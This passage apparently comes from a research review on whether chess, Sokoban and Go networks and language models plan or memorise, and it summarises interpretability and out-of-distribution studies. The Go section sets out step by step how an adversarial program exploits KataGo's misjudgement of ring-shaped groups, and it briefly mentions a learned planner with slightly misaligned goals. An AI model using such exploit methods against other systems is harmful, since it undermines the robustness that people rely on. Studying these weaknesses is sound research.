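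Heuristics can also overrule the look-ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out a move after each layer by switching off what the later layers add. In one example, the readout first favors queen moves, then captures, then checks, and only at the end the winning knight sacrifice. Playing strength rises slowly to a rating of 1117 after layer 11, then jumps to 1356, 1670 and 2268 over the last three layers. The early ratings are probably too low, since the network was not trained to produce a move from those layers.

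Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of chess puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move and the final output didn't. Most involved a sacrifice, and in 68 percent of them the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. When they repeated the earlier interventions on 8,648 of these puzzles, they still found signs of look-ahead. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles.

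They suspected that the last layers favour safe play. To test this, they added a fixed list of numbers near the end of the network that reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on its moves. This recovered 71.7 percent of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it produced 519 new successes and 129 new failures.

The preference for safety clearly matters, but the test doesn't prove that the network had calculated every solution it lost. With the same change, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to reward sacrifices, so a network that sacrifices more readily would do better on them even if it relied entirely on patterns.

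None of this work shows look-ahead in the DeepMind chess network, though Jenner and colleagues say it is possible because that network is similar to Leela in design and strength. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* looks inside that network for pins, in which a piece can't move because it would expose its king. A probe could tell which pieces were pinned, and changing the network's internal numbers along the direction that marks a pin altered its predictions. But control tests, including one with a placebo direction for a broader concept, cast doubt on whether those changes were specific to pins. An intervention that changes a network's output may have changed more than the researchers intended.

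### Plans in Sokoban

The evidence for planning is much stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The networks in these studies learned by trial and error, with no search program to imitate. They run the same layers three times before each action and keep a memory between actions, so they can compute for far more steps than a chess network can in a single forward pass.

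Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require a planning network to form plans, evaluate them by their consequences, and act on them. They trained probes to read, for each square, whether a box would later be pushed off it and in which direction. The predicted pushes formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a blocked route for a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before acting, its plans became more accurate.

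To test whether the network acts on its plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the network's internal numbers to mark the short route as unused and the long route as the one to take. Making this change in the last layer led the player to walk the long way in 98.8 percent of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6 percent. Similar changes based on untrained probes succeeded in only 27.8 and 4.1 percent of cases. The network also solved the level by the new route, so the change had replaced one working plan with another, which is much less likely to happen by accident than a wrong answer.

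*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that the network forms plans that predict its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes moved in circles at the start of a level, which gave it extra time to compute before committing to a course of action.

A follow-up by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), explains much of how such a network builds its plans. Groups of internal numbers, several for each direction of movement, record the planned route directly on a map of the level. Small sets of parameters extend a route one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it if it leads nowhere. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

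Erasing the memory held in the 59 groups that store routes reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percentage points, while erasing the memory in the other 37 groups reduced it by 10.5. When only 37 of the route groups were erased, chosen at random to make the numbers equal, the share still fell by 41.3 points. Taufeeque and colleagues also used their account to improve the network, which had trained only on 10×10 boards. By strengthening the parameters that extend routes, they got it to solve a 40×40 level.

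This is runtime search by the definition used here, since the network generates possible future steps and compares them while it computes its answer. It also uses rules of thumb, such as continuing in a straight line unless it has to turn. Taufeeque and colleagues regard the network as a real case of the learned internal search that Hubinger and colleagues had warned about, with goals that differ slightly from those it was trained on. Training penalized every extra step, but the network stores routes without their lengths. It usually takes the shorter route only because that route tends to connect a box to its target first, and the researchers were able to exploit this to make it take the longer one.

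## How play holds up in unfamiliar positions

The capacity argument assumes that a network plays well across all possible positions, not just those like the ones in human games. To check this, researchers have to test networks on positions that people rarely reach.

Such tests also give some evidence about how a network works. A heuristic fitted to common positions relies on patterns that may not hold in others. For example, advancing the queen's pawn is a good first move in ordinary chess partly because it opens a diagonal for a bishop, but if the back row is in a different order, there may be no bishop there. A player that searches works from the rules, which are the same on every board, so its play should suffer less. It will probably still suffer somewhat, because a search that can't reach the end of the game has to score positions with heuristics.

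### Chess boards left out of training

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with the same design and size as DeepMind's largest network, using nearly the same positions. Their network names a move directly instead of scoring each legal move, so it can name an illegal one.

Before training, the researchers removed about 2.5 million positions, roughly half a percent of the total. In these, a player had more pieces of some kind than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same color. Both can arise only through pawn promotion. The researchers then tested the network on such positions, on shuffled starting positions, and on artificial boards with two kings, two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights.

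| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's top move chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-colored bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

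The legal moves on the crowded boards are good evidence against a verbatim table. There are more than $10^{21}$ such boards, far too many to store, and none was in the training data. If a table had no entry for a board, its move would have to be picked at random from the 1,968 that the notation allows, and would be legal about 3 percent of the time. The capacity argument and the novelty argument both succeed here if answering well only means making a legal move.

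A store of small rules would also produce this result. Where a knight can go depends mostly on its own square and the target square, so a rule learned on boards with two knights still works on boards with fifteen. The network's errors also fit this explanation. It made only four illegal moves on the unfamiliar puzzles, all with pinned pieces, whose freedom to move depends on an enemy piece and a king elsewhere on the board. But it handled 338 other cases with a pinned piece correctly, so it had also learned a good deal about pins.

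On the crowded boards, the network's moves were no closer to Stockfish's choices than random legal moves would be. Its move was among Stockfish's ten best only 13.8 percent of the time. These boards have roughly 60 to 70 legal moves, so a random one would be in the top ten about 15 percent of the time. This comparison may make the network's play look worse than it was, because White has so many extra pieces that many moves probably win, and Stockfish then ranks them mostly by how quickly they do so.

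The same problem affects the game positions with extra pieces, where agreement with Stockfish fell by almost half, because a player with three queens can usually win in several ways. Puzzles are a fairer test because they have only one good move at each step. Accuracy on them fell from 70.5 to 67.7 percent, a drop small enough to be chance with 1,000 puzzles in each set. An extra piece in an otherwise normal position therefore seems to do little harm to the network's play.

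Most legal chess positions aren't normal, though. Nearly all of the random positions in Tromp's sample contained odd promoted pieces, so in that respect the crowded boards are closer to a typical legal position than anything from a human game. If answering well means playing strong moves, there is little reason to believe that this network answers well across the input space. The capacity argument then has to rely on the likely positions, or on a weaker standard of success, such as playing legal moves.

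### Shuffled pieces and a changed goal

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play whole games of two chess variants. In Chess960, the back-row pieces start in the same shuffled order for both sides. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything.

The network's first moves in Chess960 look like a preference carried over from ordinary openings. It moved a pawn to d4 or c4 in 72 percent of the 959 unfamiliar starting positions. Stockfish chose one of those two moves in only 28 percent of the positions, and in the rest it chose among many other moves.

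The network took 61 percent of the points in ordinary chess and 36 percent in Chess960 against five weakened versions of Stockfish. In each Chess960 game, full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides, so the network's lower score there can't be due only to the first few moves.

On Lichess, however, the network's rating was about the same in both games, 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorized openings and familiar patterns, so the network's human opponents lost strength along with it. That is plausible, but the Lichess comparison is weak because the network's opponents were people in 57 percent of the Chess960 games and only 14 percent of the fast ordinary ones, and because the site rates the two games separately. The matches against Stockfish are better evidence, and they show a clear loss of strength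 in Chess960.

In Horde, the network made legal moves 96 percent of the time but took only 15 percent of the points against a version of Stockfish adapted to the variant. It won 31 of its 250 games as White and 45 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its results table shows that 76 is the total.) White has no king in Horde, so Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces, and a general preference for captures happens to serve that goal. The ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde because its search is designed around checkmate. So heuristics can adapt better than search when the goal changes.

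All of this concerns a fairly weak player. The DeepMind network is much stronger and may have learned more that carries over to unfamiliar positions, but nobody seems to have given it the same tests.

### Language models on random boards

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested general-purpose language models, which learn chess only from whatever their training text contains, on three kinds of position, with 500 of each. The common positions each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The nearby positions came from ten random legal moves by each side and were not in the database. For the random positions, a program placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random on the board.

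Each model received a position as text and had to name the best move. Pleiss and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate how much worse the position was after the model's move than after the best move. They measured this loss in pawns, capped it at 10, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 10.

| Model | Illegal moves: common | Nearby | Random | Average loss: common | Nearby | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
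| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% | 6.5 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% | 1.7 | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% | 0.6 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% | 0.1 | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% | 0.3 | 4.3 | 8.3 |

The GPT figures are for moves written as a start and target square, and the others are for standard chess notation, so small differences between companies' models mean little. The Gemini and Claude models ran at their lowest reasoning settings.

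Every model played worse as the positions became stranger. Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their best evidence, because the rules are the same in every position and a player who knew them shouldn't break them more often in a strange one. They are more cautious about the quality of the moves, since strange positions may be harder to play and the study included no human players for comparison.

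The illegal-move rates have a similar problem. The player to move was in check in 54 percent of the random positions, compared with 0.4 percent of the common ones, and a check makes most moves illegal. Positions with a check accounted for 57 to 97 percent of the illegal moves on random boards, depending on the model, so much of the rise comes from failing to notice and answer a check. Unfamiliarity still matters, because GPT-4o's illegal-move rate in positions without a check rose from 32.7 percent on nearby boards to 51.7 percent on random ones.

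Claude's 72 percent is too high for another reason. Pleiss and colleagues had to limit the length of its answers, and 200 of its 500 answers on random boards reached that limit. Without those answers, the figure is 54.3 percent.

Pleiss and colleagues ran Leela Chess Zero on the same positions with two seconds of search per move. It never made an illegal move, but its average loss still varied about fourteenfold across the three sets, from 0.04 to 0.54 pawns. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had a sixteenfold difference between common and random positions. Such ratios are therefore weak evidence of whether a player searches. The comparison with random play is more informative. Even with illegal moves excluded, none of the GPT models with little or no reasoning beat random legal moves on the random boards.

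Reasoning, in which the model writes out its working before it answers, removed about four fifths of the illegal moves on the random boards, which almost certainly nobody had ever seen, and all of them on the nearby boards. At the moderate setting, GPT-5 produced about 3,400 tokens per common position and 17,000 per random one. Pleiss and colleagues note that each additional token brought a smaller relative improvement on the random boards, and infer that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization. This seems too strong, given how many illegal moves reasoning removed on unfamiliar boards. A model that writes out its working can check candidate moves against the rules one at a time, whether or not it has seen the board before. Pleiss and colleagues didn't analyze the written reasoning, so it isn't clear how often GPT-5 did this.

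OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since these tests, so the error rates are probably out of date. They also don't show the limit of what networks can do, because the specialized network of Mészáros and colleagues, with only 270 million parameters, made legal moves on 90 percent of the strangest boards it was tested on. The two tests used different boards, but the gap in results suggests that applying the rules on odd boards depends heavily on how much chess a network has learned.

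### Counting mistakes in solved endgames

In unfamiliar positions the right move is often unclear, and researchers have to trust Stockfish. Endgame tablebases remove this difficulty for positions with up to seven pieces. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, Haque (2021) used them to count a Leela network's mistakes. A mistake was any move that turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. She tested every distinct position in a selection of endings, except positions where all legal moves lead to the same result.

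| Ending (each side also has a king) | Positions | Mistakes by the network alone | With a search of 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against nothing | 8,596 | 5 | 0 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |
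| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |

The network alone was wrong in 0.23 percent of the four-piece positions on average. A version saved near the start of training was wrong in 7 to 12 percent of them. The fully trained network was wrong in 1.86 percent of a sample of positions from a harder five-piece ending, queen and rook against queen.

These rates are very low for a network without search, and unlike most tests, this one covers an entire region of the input space. The rates alone don't rule out a lookup table, because the network's dimensions imply roughly 80 million parameters, enough to store a move for each of the 21 million four-piece positions.

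Haque sorted the positions by the number of moves to checkmate or, for draws, by how long a player could hold out after a losing mistake. The network alone made more mistakes in the groups that contained few positions, even when checkmate was close. Once she added the search, mistakes remained only in the long wins and draws.

A shorter account by Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*, reports that fewer than 4 percent of positions in the queen against rook ending are draws. The network was wrong in 2 percent of these draws, compared with 0.15 percent of the wins.

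Patterns learned from examples should behave this way, since they are least reliable where examples are scarce. A reliable general search inside the network should have solved the short positions however rare they were, as the external search did. The result counts against such a search in this network, but not against a narrower look-ahead for particular tactics, like the one researchers found in another Leela network. It also assumes that lengths with few positions were rare in training. Haque and colleagues counted how many positions of each length exist, but left counting how often they appeared in training for future work.

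Search sometimes made the play worse. In one ending with a pawn on each side, the network alone advanced its pawn and would have won. With 400 to 1,600 steps of search, Leela instead chose a king move that only draws, because the network overrated the resulting position. It settled on the winning move again only after about 2,700 steps. In a five-piece position, the search was right for its first 36 steps and then wrong until step 80,187.

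### Ring-shaped groups in Go

The most dramatic failures of this kind are in Go. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, combines a network with a search and plays far above human level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network to predict its replies, but had no access to its parameters.

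Wang and colleagues' first attacker beat KataGo's network by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. They blocked this with a simple rule about passing and trained a second attacker, which used a different trick.

1. It lets KataGo surround one of its groups of stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring.
2. It gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could still save the ring but plays elsewhere.
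3. It fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures all of it, which decides the game.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. A human amateur can see the danger and beat the attacker easily. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo player online. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Without the trick, KataGo has the advantage over humans. When Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, played KataGo in 2026, he received two stones and extra time to make the match roughly equal, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

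KataGo's developer suggested that the network judges whether a group is safe by a local rule that breaks down on large groups. The developer thought the cause might be the network's convolutional design, in which each layer combines information only from neighboring points. For example, each stone might pass its neighbors a count of the nearby empty points. This can give a sensible total in a chain with two ends, but in a ring the same points can be counted twice, so the group looks safer than it is. Nobody has shown that KataGo's network does this.

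Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that idea in a follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, by training a strong Go program with a transformer instead of a convolutional network. It lost to the same kind of attack, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. They suspect the cause may be self-play training, since a program that trains only against copies of itself may never have to learn about such rings.

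Tseng and colleagues also tested two ways of training away the weakness. In the first, KataGo's developers had begun starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. In the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds, each time training a defender against the latest attacker and then a new attacker against that defender. The table includes the attacks on each version. A visit is one step of the search, which usually examines a new position.

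| Go program | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | no search | 100% |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo trained on rings, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on rings, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence worked well against the attacks used in training but poorly against new ones. Most of the new attacks were also rings, with a different size or different stones inside, and these variations hardly matter to people. The programs seem to have learned about particular kinds of ring without learning what the rings have in common, as one would expect if they store fairly narrow patterns.

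Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use rings. In it, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper searches.

KataGo's training site announced stronger networks in March and April 2026, but the announcements report no tests against these attacks, so it is unclear how vulnerable the current version is.

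The attacks on KataGo show little about how common the positions it misplays are. The attackers searched for these positions deliberately, and players had used KataGo for years without finding them. The attacks also don't support the memorization hypothesis, because a program can misjudge certain rings of stones and still handle vastly more positions than it could store.

These games show that a system can search and still fail on strange inputs. We know KataGo searches without having to look inside it. Even with 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour, it lost 36 of 50 games. Its network determines which moves the search examines most and estimates how promising the resulting positions are. If the network scores a ring as safe, the search probably spends little effort on the moves that would capture it. Someone who saw only the games might well conclude that KataGo plays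 by rules of thumb and never looks ahead.

Wang and colleagues found that the attacker won less often as KataGo searched more. One attacker in the later study beat the nine-round defender in 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Researchers can measure this because KataGo's search is a separate program that they can turn up or down, unlike a search inside a forward pass. That kind of search could rely on equally faulty judgements and fail in the same way.
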